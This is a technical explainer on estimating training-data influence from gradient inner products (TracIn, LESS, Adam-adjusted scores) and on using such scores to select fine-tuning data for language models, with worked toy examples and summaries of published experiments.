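# Estimating Training-Data Influence from Gradient Inner Products and Using It to Select Fine-Tuning Data for Language Models

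## Training, gradients and the problem of choosing fine-tuning data

Training-data influence is how much individual training examples change what a machine-learning model does. Estimating it is useful for fine-tuning large language models, because a developer often has hundreds of thousands of training examples and wants a model that is good at one particular thing, and probably only some of those examples will help. An influence score estimates how much training on one example lowers the model's error on another. Two well-known methods, TracIn (2020) and LESS (2024), compute such scores from gradients, the same quantities used to train the model.

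### A step of training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7B, a language model used in many experiments in this field, has about seven billion parameters. A loss function turns the model's output on one example into a single number, which is small when the output is good. We write the parameters as a vector $\theta$ and the loss on an example $z$ as $\ell(z;\theta)$.

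The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of that loss, with one entry for each parameter. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, currently (1, 2), and its gradient on some example is (3, 4). The 4 means that raising the second parameter by a tiny amount raises the loss by about four times that amount. To bring the loss down, both parameters should move the other way. Gradient descent moves them that way, and a small positive number called the learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far they go:

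$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

With a learning rate of 0.01, the toy parameters go from (1, 2) to (0.97, 1.96). Real training usually takes many steps, each using the average gradient of a small random batch of examples. This random sampling is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). An epoch is one pass through the training set, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

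A gradient describes the loss only near the current parameters. Each training step changes the parameters, which slightly changes every example's gradient, so what a model gains from an example depends partly on when the example appears in training.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token across huge amounts of text, which gives it general linguistic competence. Fine-tuning then adapts the model with a much smaller, curated dataset. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples that each pair an instruction in ordinary language with a good response.

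The loss on such an example depends on how much probability the model gives to the response, token by token. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use the standard form. For an instruction $s$ and a response of $T$ tokens $c_1,\dots,c_T$, the loss is the average

$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid s, c_1,\dots,c_{t-1})$$

If the response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.40. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The tokens of the instruction add no terms to the loss.

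Updating all seven billion parameters takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a product of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. LoRA seems to lose little quality at the dataset sizes that matter here. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it matches full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets and falls behind once the dataset exceeds what the added matrices can hold. LoRA also shortens the gradients used for influence scores, because it trains fewer parameters. On Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues' LoRA gradients have less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters.

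Most fine-tuning also replaces plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*. It gives each parameter its own step size, based on running averages of that parameter's past gradients and of their squares. A newer optimizer, Muon, has become an efficient alternative for pretraining, but Adam remains the usual choice for fine-tuning. This is because simply switching a model pretrained with Adam to Muon makes the fine-tuned result worse, as Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*

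### Comparing two gradients

Gradient-based scores compare the gradient of a training example with the gradient of an example from the target task. The simplest comparison is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradient vectors and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. A positive inner product means the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero means they are at right angles, and a negative one means they point in broadly opposite directions.

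The inner product also grows with the lengths of the vectors. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing the inner product by both lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

The inner product and cosine similarity can rank training examples differently. Suppose the target example has gradient (3, 4) and two training examples have gradients (4, 3) and (10, 0). The first training example has an inner product of 24 with the target and a cosine similarity of 0.96. The second has a higher inner product, 30, but a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Its inner product is higher because its gradient is longer, even though that gradient points in a rather different direction from the target's. Which measure is better for language models depends partly on theory (the inner product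 is the one that estimates the effect of a gradient-descent step) and partly on how gradients behave on real text.

The sign of a score follows the convention in Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. A training example has positive influence if it improves the measure of interest and negative influence if it worsens it. Here the measure is the loss on the target example, so an example with positive influence lowers that loss.

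### The selection problem

Training on less data costs less money and, more importantly, can produce a better model. Xia and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on a mixture of instruction datasets did worse than models trained on a part of it. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, cite a case where users preferred a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to models fine-tuned on noisier datasets ten times larger.

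Whether a subset is good depends on its purpose. Princeton's *Using LESS Data to Tune Models*, a blog post about LESS, distinguishes between finding a small subset that represents the whole dataset and finding the examples most relevant to a particular task, even if they differ greatly from the rest of the dataset. Influence scores for fine-tuning are mostly used for the second purpose, which the post calls transfer data selection.

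Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, state the problem exactly. There is a candidate pool $D$ of $N$ training examples. There are $M$ target examples $q_1,\dots,q_M$, drawn from the task of interest (papers also call them validation or query examples). And there is a budget $B$, the number of pool examples that the developer may use. Write $\theta_S$ for the parameters that result from training on a subset $S$. The task is to find

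$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S\subseteq D,\ |S|=B}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(q_j;\theta_S)$$

The goal is to find the subset of the permitted size that gives the lowest average loss on the target examples after training. The developer cares about new questions from the same task but doesn't have them when selecting the data, so the target examples serve as a substitute.

In practice, the pool of training data is large and the set of target examples is tiny. Xia and colleagues select 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. They have 285 target examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and only nine for TyDiQA, which tests question answering in nine languages, with one example per language. When they trained on the target examples alone, performance dropped drastically. Ivison and colleagues work with pools of up to 5.8 million examples, which is closer to what developers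 of deployed models use.

Training a model on every possible subset and keeping the best is infeasible, because with a pool of 270,000 examples and a budget of 13,500, the number of subsets has about 23,000 digits. Smarter search does not make the exact problem tractable either. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes it as NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method for it would also solve a large class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Most methods therefore score each pool example on its own against the target examples and keep the highest scorers. This requires 270,000 scores, which is a lot of computation but feasible. It also assumes that the value of a subset follows from the values of its members taken one at a time.

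The formula selects for the lowest loss, but developers mostly want the highest accuracy. Loss measures how much probability the model gives to one reference answer, while accuracy measures how often the answer it produces is right. Lower loss often brings higher accuracy, but Nayak and colleagues found a clear exception. They trained Llama-2-7B on 500 pool examples close to the target examples, measuring closeness with either LESS gradients or an off-the-shelf text-embedding model. The examples chosen with the embedding model left a much higher loss on the target examples but gave better task performance on four of the five tasks. Even with an accurate estimate of loss, a developer who wants correct answers can therefore choose the wrong data.

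### Baselines

Gradients take a lot of computation, so a gradient-based score has to outperform simpler ways of choosing the same amount of data to be worth using. Ivison and colleagues call random selection from the pool "a common strong baseline", and they also test a version that draws equally from each source dataset. BM25, a standard text-search formula, ranks pool examples by the words they share with the target examples. Hidden-state similarity turns the model's internal activations on each example into one vector and compares the vectors by cosine similarity, without using gradients. Xia and colleagues use the final-layer activations at the last token, while Ivison and colleagues average the last layer over all tokens, weighted by position, in a variant they call RDS+.

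Nayak and colleagues also test the model without fine-tuning it on selected data, a control that many papers omit. If the model already does well on the task, even the best subset may not improve it.

### Different uses need different tests

Researchers use influence scores to select useful data, to trace a model's behaviour to the training data behind it, and to find and remove harmful data. The same formula can produce the scores for all three uses, but a score that works well for one may work badly for another.

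Testing a selection method means training a model on the subset it chooses and measuring performance on new questions from the task. Comparisons must use the same budget, model and training procedure, or a difference in results may have nothing to do with the choice of data.

Tracing starts with something a model already does and looks for the training examples that caused it. The direct test is to remove the suspected examples, retrain and see whether the behaviour changes. High accuracy after training on the top-scoring examples would not show that the scores had identified the cause. A test that needs less computation plants examples whose connection to the behaviour is known and checks whether the scores find them, but it can mislead. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for such methods, that in earlier tests of tracing facts the supporting examples often shared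 words with the model's output, so BM25 could find them by word matching alone. They therefore changed names in the supporting examples, such as replacing Microsoft with Google, to break the overlap.

Removing harmful data also risks removing good data. Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and measure how well each method ranks the unsafe ones at the top. In a harder version, the harmless data includes safe refusals of toxic requests. These look much like the unsafe examples but train the model towards the opposite behaviour, and gradient-based scores often fail to distinguish the two.

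In Jiao and colleagues' tests on Llama models with eight billion parameters, LESS's performance varied widely by task. When tracing facts, it ranked a supporting example at or near the top almost every time (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.991, where 1 is perfect, against 0.826 for BM25). When it selected data for MMLU, accuracy was 60.0%, no better than the 60.2% average for random selection. In the harder version of the search for unsafe examples, it scored 0.372 out of 1, while WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise harmful text, scored 0.817.

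The method that best recognises harmful training examples is not necessarily the best at identifying which of them do the damage. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on an equal mix of good and bad advice. Training on bad advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions too. WildGuard separated the bad advice from the good almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Influence scores that also account for the curvature of the loss reached 0.9171. But when Paulo and colleagues filtered the data by each score and retrained the model, the influence scores were at least as good at changing how often it gave harmful answers.

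## How an inner product estimates the effect of a training step

When a model takes a gradient-descent step on one example, its loss on another example falls by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of the two gradients. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, so it is accurate only for small steps. TracIn sums these estimates over a training run to estimate how much each training example contributed to the model's performance on a target example.

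### The derivation

Let $z$ be a training example, $q$ a target example and $\theta$ the current parameters. A training step changes the parameters by a small vector $\Delta$. The first-order Taylor expansion treats the target loss near $\theta$ as a straight slope, with the gradient as its steepness:

$$\ell(q;\theta+\Delta) \approx \ell(q;\theta) + \nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\Delta$$

The last term is the inner product of the target's gradient and the parameter change. For a gradient-descent step on $z$, the change is $\Delta = -\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. Putting this into the expansion gives

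$$\ell(q;\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \ell(q;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

and moving the losses to one side gives the drop in target loss:

$$\ell(q;\theta) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

A positive inner product therefore predicts that the target loss will fall. The estimate needs only the two gradients at the current parameters, so it can be computed without taking the step. It is also symmetric, meaning that to first order, a step on $z$ changes the loss on $q$ by as much as a step on $q$ would change the loss on $z$. Cosine similarity does not estimate the size of the drop because it ignores the gradients' lengths.

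### The estimate in a model with two weights

A linear model with two weights shows how the estimate works and where it fails. The model's prediction for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the vector of weights, and both weights start at zero. The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\cdot x - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is $(w\cdot x - y)\,x$.

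The training example is $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 1$. The model predicts 0, so the gradient is (−1, −1). The target example, $x = (1,0)$ with $y = 1$, has a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of (−1, 0). The inner product of the two gradients is 1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the estimated drop in target loss is 0.1. The actual step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1). The model then predicts 0.1 for the target, and the loss falls to ½ × 0.9² = 0.405, a true drop of 0.095.

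At a learning rate of 1, the estimated drop is 1.0, which is impossible because the target loss starts at 0.5 and can't go below zero. The step moves the weights to (1, 1), which makes the target prediction exactly right, so the true drop is 0.5.

Now suppose the training example is $x = (1,0)$ with $y = -1$, which has the same input as the target but the opposite answer. Its gradient is (1, 0), and its inner product with the target's gradient is −1, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the target loss should rise by about 0.1. The step moves the weights to (−0.1, 0) and raises the target loss to 0.605, an actual increase of 0.105.

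| Training example | Learning rate | Estimated drop | True drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$ | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $x=(1,1)$, $y=1$ | 3 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| $x=(1,0)$, $y=-1$ | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.105 |

For the helpful example, the true drop is exactly $\eta - \eta^2/2$. The estimate includes only the first term; the second comes from the curvature of the loss. At a learning rate of 3, the step overshoots so far that the target loss rises by 1.5, although the estimated drop is 3.

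*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) gives a limit on this error. If the gradient of the target loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance moved, the estimate is off by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$, where $g$ is the training gradient. In the two-weight model, $\beta$ is 1. For the helpful example at a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 0.01 and the actual error is 0.005. The limit grows with the square of the training gradient's length, while the estimate grows only in proportion to the length, so the estimate is least reliable for examples with very long gradients, which also tend to get extreme scores.

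### How accurate it is for real training steps

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* and tested it on a small network with 240,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. At each training step, they compared the estimated change in loss on 100 test images with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. But each step used a whole batch of training images, so the test checked only the batch's total effect, not each image's share. The correlation would also stay high if every estimate were too large by the same factor.

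Later tests on language models measured the error more directly. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) took random subsets of training batches for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and computed how a plain gradient step on each subset would change the loss on a validation text. After they discarded the most extreme 20% of cases, the first-order estimate was generally within 5% of the true change at a learning rate of 0.001 and within 10% at 0.0001. A smaller step should give a smaller error, and they attributed the reversal to dividing by very small changes in loss and to numerical error.

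Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, tested how far parameters can move before the approximation fails. For each of 100 factual statements, they moved the parameters of one layer of Qwen3-4B a fixed distance along the gradient of the correct answer's score. They then fitted a line relating the actual change in the score to the predicted change. A slope of 1 would mean that the prediction has the right size. The slope was 1.00 for a distance of 0.0001 and 0.89 for 0.01, but only 0.21 for 0.1, where the prediction explained 19% of the variation. These distances are lengths of the whole parameter change, so they aren't comparable to learning rates. The experiment also measured each statement's effect on itself, not on other statements.

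*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from actual fine-tuning with DPO and PPO, two methods that train a model on preferences and rewards. At a series of checkpoints, it compared the inner product with the exact one-step change in loss on the final model's own responses, and the two matched almost perfectly (a squared correlation of about 1). The training gradient came from the whole objective, so this too tests the estimate of a step's total effect.

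The estimate therefore seems sound for one small gradient-descent step, including in language models. But fine-tuning takes many steps, and a developer wants to know their combined effect.

### TracIn adds up the steps

TracIn starts from an idealised kind of training that uses one example at a time. At step $t$ the model trains on example $z_t$, and its parameters go from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The idealised influence of $z$ on $q$ is the total drop in target loss over the steps that used $z$:

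$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \big[\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

Over the whole training set, these scores add up exactly to the total drop in target loss. Each step trains on one example, so adding up the scores of all $n$ examples is the same as adding up the drops of all $T$ steps. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so every loss except the first and last cancels:

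$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i,q) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\ell(q;\theta_t) - \ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\big] = \ell(q;\theta_0) - \ell(q;\theta_T)$$

For instance, if we train the two-weight model at a learning rate of 0.1, first on the helpful example and then on the harmful one, the target loss goes from 0.5 to 0.405 and then to 0.510. The examples score 0.095 and −0.105, which sum to the total drop in loss, −0.010 (a slight rise). If we reverse the order, the loss goes from 0.5 to 0.605 and then to 0.490, and the helpful example scores 0.115 instead of 0.095. The data is the same in both runs, so an example's idealised influence depends on the particular training run.

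TracIn itself replaces each exact drop with the first-order estimate:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

**Sharing credit within a batch.** Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that training on one example at a time would be far too slow in practice. With a batch of $b$ examples, there is no obvious way to divide the actual change in loss among them, but the first-order estimate is easy to divide. The target gradient's inner product with the batch's average gradient is the average of its inner products with the individual examples' gradients. Pruthi and colleagues therefore give each example its own term, $\frac{1}{b}\,\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. If the two-weight model trains on the helpful and harmful examples as one batch at a learning rate of 0.1, the helpful example gets +0.05 and the harmful one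 gets −0.05. The average gradient is (0, −0.5), so the step changes only the second weight, which has no effect on the target, and the target loss stays at 0.5.

Game theory also supports this division. The Shapley value gives each member of a team an average of what that member adds to every smaller team it could join. Wang and colleagues showed that, in the first-order estimate, an example's Shapley value is its own term, because the example adds the same amount whichever other examples are in the batch. This is no longer true once the estimate includes curvature, because what an example adds then depends on the others in the batch.

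**Using checkpoints.** To compute TracIn exactly, a developer must either know the target examples before training starts or replay the whole run. Pruthi and colleagues considered this impractical, so they use $k$ saved checkpoints with parameters $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate in the interval before checkpoint $i$. The formula assumes that between consecutive checkpoints, training visits every example exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It also uses the gradients at the next checkpoint instead of those at the time of each visit, so the scores only approximately add up to the total drop in target loss.

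The scores depend on which checkpoints are used. On MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint, because by the end the loss has flattened out and the gradients are small. Adding more checkpoints improved the match, especially checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, scores from different checkpoints revealed mislabelled images in different classes. An early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks.

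Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage in using checkpoints, because the scores no longer depend on the order in which one run visited the examples. Wang and colleagues, however, warn in the Shapley paper that checkpoint scores may differ a lot from the step-by-step ones and depend heavily on which checkpoints are available. They instead compute the step-by-step scores during training, which works if the target examples are available before training starts.

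Several variants change the checkpoints or the gradients:

- GradDot uses only the last checkpoint, and GradCos does the same with cosine similarity. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, note that using just the last checkpoint is common because several checkpoints take much more computation.
- *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each pretraining example at one checkpoint only, the one at the start of the interval in which the model saw it.
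- If the target has no correct answer to compute a loss from, the gradient of the model's prediction can replace the gradient of the target loss, as Liu and Pruthi (2021), in *TracIn*, explain.

### Proponents and opponents

Pruthi and colleagues call training examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents. They chose these words over "helpful" and "harmful" because a target example can be mislabeled, and lowering the loss on a mislabeled example is not an improvement.

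Liu and Pruthi illustrate the terms with a photograph of a zucchini strapped in by a car's seatbelt. Training images of zucchinis are proponents because they lower the loss on the label "zucchini", while images labeled "seatbelt" are opponents. An example can also be a proponent without belonging to the target's class. One image labeled "sunglasses" is a proponent because it contains a seatbelt, so training on it teaches the model that a visible seatbelt doesn't always mean the label "seatbelt".

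The 2020 paper also includes a small experiment with a text classifier that sorts Wikipedia entries into 14 classes. For an entry about the Spanish prime minister Manuel Azaña, in the class "office holder", the top opponents were three entries in the class "artist". Two were about artists who were also politicians, a poet and a pop singer, and the third was about a musician whose father is a politician. It seems reasonable that these mentions of politics could confuse the classifier. But before making the list, Pruthi and colleagues removed the training examples that the model got wrong. Such examples have high losses and long gradients, so they appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many different targets, whether or not they had much to do with them.

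### Scoring examples the model never trained on

The checkpoint formula can score an example that was never in the training set, because all it needs from the example is its gradient. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score can also be read as a counterfactual estimate of how much the target loss would have fallen if training had visited the example at each checkpoint. Data selection depends on this reading, since the aim is to score a large pool before training on most of it. In LESS, for example, Xia and colleagues train briefly on a random part of the pool and then score all of it.

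Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shall Your Data Strategy Work?*, used the same idea to judge whole types of training data from a few examples. They fine-tuned a Chinese version of Llama-2-7B on 6,400 instruction examples and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. They then scored probe examples from outside this set. To make scores comparable between checkpoints, they divided the inner product by the target gradient's inner product with itself:

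$$\text{RelInf}(z,q;\theta) = \frac{\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(q;\theta)}{\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(q;\theta)}$$

A ratio of 1 means a step on the probe lowers the target loss about as much as a step on the target itself. In the two-weight model, the helpful example has a ratio of exactly 1.

Peng and colleagues asked whether examples with written-out reasoning help a model on questions that need only a direct answer. When probe and target came from different tasks, the reasoning examples had a small ratio of about 0.05 after the first 150 steps, consistently higher than that of ordinary question-and-answer examples. When probe and target came from the same task, the ordinary examples scored higher. They then trained models with and without larger amounts of each type of data, and the results agreed with the scores. This supports using the scores to compare types of data,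 but it doesn't show that they can rank single examples within a type.

The counterfactual also holds the checkpoints fixed. An example outside the training set didn't contribute to them, so the score estimates how one extra training step on it would affect a model that otherwise trains as before. If a developer then trains on thousands of newly selected examples, the parameters will move away from those checkpoints and the gradients will change too.

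### Self-influence and mislabelled images

A training example's influence on its own loss is called self-influence. When $q = z$, each term of the formula is the learning rate times the squared length of the example's gradient, so self-influence is never negative. Pruthi and colleagues expected mislabelled examples to have high self-influence because they are outliers. Training on the rest of the data moves the model away from the wrong label, so the model learns that label mostly from the example itself.

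They tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For 10% of the images, they replaced the correct label with the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. They then trained an image classifier on this data and ranked all the training images by self-influence, using only the gradients of the classifier's last layer. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with 20% for a random order. The two other methods tested, influence functions and representer points, found less than 50%. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other methods. Weighting all checkpoints equally instead of by learning rate made little difference.

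More recent work shows that this success depends on having early checkpoints. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with human-annotated labels, 40% of which were wrong, until the models had learned at least 99% of the wrong labels. By then a wrong label has a small loss and a short gradient, much like a correct one. Self-influence at the final checkpoint separated wrong labels from right ones with a score of only 0.73 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Summing self-influence over five checkpoints mostly preserved the signal, but so did using just the loss at the earliest checkpoint. Self-influence therefore seems to find wrong labels largely because the model hasn't learned them yet, which the loss also shows.

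### Why these tests prove little about language models

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) distinguishes self-influence, a sign of memorisation, from cross-influence, the effect of training on one example on another. Choosing fine-tuning data requires cross-influence. Self-influence depends only on the gradient's length, because a gradient always points in the same direction as itself. A method could therefore rank mislabelled images perfectly by self-influence and still be useless for telling whether two different examples have gradients that agree, which is what data selection relies on most.

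The models were also very different from those that developers fine-tune now. Llama-2-7B has about 29,000 times as many parameters as the MNIST network. An image classifier picks one label from a short list, while a language model writes a response that may be hundreds of tokens long and can be correct in many wordings. The CIFAR-10 model trained on the same images for 270 epochs, whereas a developer selecting fine-tuning data wants to score examples the model may never have seen.

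Even the shortcut of using only the last layer may not carry over. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argued that later layers exaggerate influence, because large gradients from different examples cancel out during training but still produce large scores. It recommended using the model's first layer, the word embeddings, instead. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), Vitel and Chhabra disagreed after testing four language models, the largest of which was Mistral 7B. They added noise to the training data of eight language-understanding tasks, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained. The middle attention layers gave better scores than the first or last layers, and the amount of cancellation did not reliably predict which layers would work. This experiment is closer to data selection, though finding corrupted examples is still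 easier than ranking good ones.

Tests of cross-influence in language models have had mixed results. Isonuma and Titov fine-tuned T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of four small datasets, and measured each dataset's actual importance by leaving it out and retraining. They did this for two sets of synthetic tasks. In both, TracIn correctly scored the two datasets related to the test task above the two unrelated ones, but it put the related pair in the wrong order. GradDot, which uses only the last checkpoint, did worse, ranking an unrelated dataset above the most important one in one of the two sets.

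An influence score can also be accurate about the loss and still mislead a developer about what the model will learn. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients for 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", each followed by the same answer. The average cosine similarity between the paired gradients was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. The gradients would point in opposite directions if training on a fact also taught the model to reject its negation. To first order, a step that makes "Paris" more likely after the first prompt also makes it more likely after the second, so an influence score would correctly count that step as lowering the loss on the false statement "The capital of France is not Paris".

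## Adapting the score to Adam and to answers of different lengths

LESS changes TracIn's score to suit how developers fine-tune language models. It replaces the training example's gradient with the step that Adam would take, and it replaces the inner product with cosine similarity so that short answers don't dominate. It also computes gradients at checkpoints from a short warm-up run, because the checkpoints that the theory requires don't exist yet when the developer chooses the data. Of these changes, only the one for Adam follows from the derivation of the one-step estimate.

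### Replacing the gradient with the Adam update

TracIn's estimate comes from putting a gradient-descent step into the Taylor expansion of the target loss, but Adam takes a different step. Write $m$ for Adam's running average of past gradients, known as momentum, and $v$ for its running average of their squares. When Adam trains on example $z$ at step $t$, it updates both averages and changes the parameters by $-\eta\,\Gamma(z,\theta)$, where

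$$\Gamma(z,\theta)=\frac{m'}{\sqrt{v'+\epsilon}},\qquad m'=\frac{\beta_1 m+(1-\beta_1)\nabla\ell(z;\theta)}{1-\beta_1^t},\qquad v'=\frac{\beta_2 v+(1-\beta_2)\nabla\ell(z;\theta)^2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

These operations apply to each parameter separately. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. The divisors correct for the averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Putting this step into the expansion gives

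$$\ell(q;\theta)-\ell(q;\theta_{\text{new}})\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\Gamma(z,\theta)$$

The target's gradient needs no adjustment for Adam because it enters the formula as the slope of the target loss, which is the same whichever optimizer takes the step.

Dividing by the square root of $v'$ can change which example scores highest. Suppose a model has two parameters, with typical gradients of about 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The target gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (5, 0) and (0, 0.2). Their plain inner products with the target are 5 and 0.2. If we ignore momentum, Adam turns the two gradients into roughly (0.5, 0) and (0, 2), so the scores become 0.5 and 2, which reverses the order.

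On real data the correction seems to matter less. Xia and colleagues selected 5% of their pool three times, scoring examples by plain gradients, by Adam updates and by the signs of the gradients, which approximate Adam's steps early in training. They then trained Llama-2-7B on each subset and averaged the results on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Adam updates scored 50.5, plain gradients 49.7 and signs 47.8, against 46.0 for random selection. Plain gradients gave most of the improvement over random selection, and on TyDiQA they were slightly ahead of Adam. Adam's average advantage of 0.8 points is small, since LESS's results on a single benchmark vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.7 points.

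Matching the score to the optimizer may not be the right aim. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of 124 and 720 million parameters, choosing each batch with scores based on different optimizers' update rules. Scores based on the update rule of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, worked best even when the models were trained with a different optimizer, Muon. This result may not carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning.

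### What momentum does to the ranking

With $\beta_1=0.9$, nine-tenths of the weight in the numerator of Adam's update goes to momentum from earlier steps, which is the same for every candidate. We can therefore write the update as a shared part $s$ plus the candidate's own part $c_z$. This split is only approximate, because the candidate's gradient also affects $v'$, but it gets just a thousandth of the weight there. The inner product with the target gradient then splits too:

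$$\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot\Gamma(z,\theta)\approx\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot s+\nabla\ell(q;\theta)\cdot c_z$$

The first term is nearly the same for every candidate, so it hardly affects the ranking. Fan and colleagues drop it, and Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Filter-then-Weight*, a method that selects data during fine-tuning. *Filter-then-Weight* also freezes $v$ at its value from the previous step, since it changes slowly. Adam's rescaling then becomes a fixed factor for each parameter, so the method can apply it once to the target gradient instead of to every candidate's gradient.

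Under cosine similarity, the part of the update that the candidates share can change their ranking. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0) and the shared part is (4, 4). Candidate A's own part is (2, 2) and candidate B's is (1, −2), so their full updates are (6, 6) and (5, 2).

| Candidate | Inner product, own part | Cosine, own part | Inner product, full update | Cosine, full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
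| A | 2 | 0.71 | 6 | 0.71 |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.93 |

Without momentum, A has both a higher inner product and a higher cosine than B. With momentum included, A's inner product is still one point higher, and a step on A would still lower the target loss more. But B's full update has the higher cosine, because B's gradient cancels some of the momentum that points away from the target.

The shared momentum also makes the sign of a score harder to interpret. An example with a gradient of zero contributes nothing to training, but its Adam update still contains the momentum, so it gets a positive score whenever the momentum points broadly towards the target. Xia and colleagues found no training example in the pool with a negative similarity to their MMLU target examples, and the shared momentum may be part of the reason.

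Xia and colleagues found that the Adam update gets much shorter as the answer gets longer, which suggests that momentum doesn't dominate the update. If it did, all updates would be about equally long. Momentum has nine times the weight of a single example's gradient, but it can be short compared with that gradient because it averages many gradients that partly cancel.

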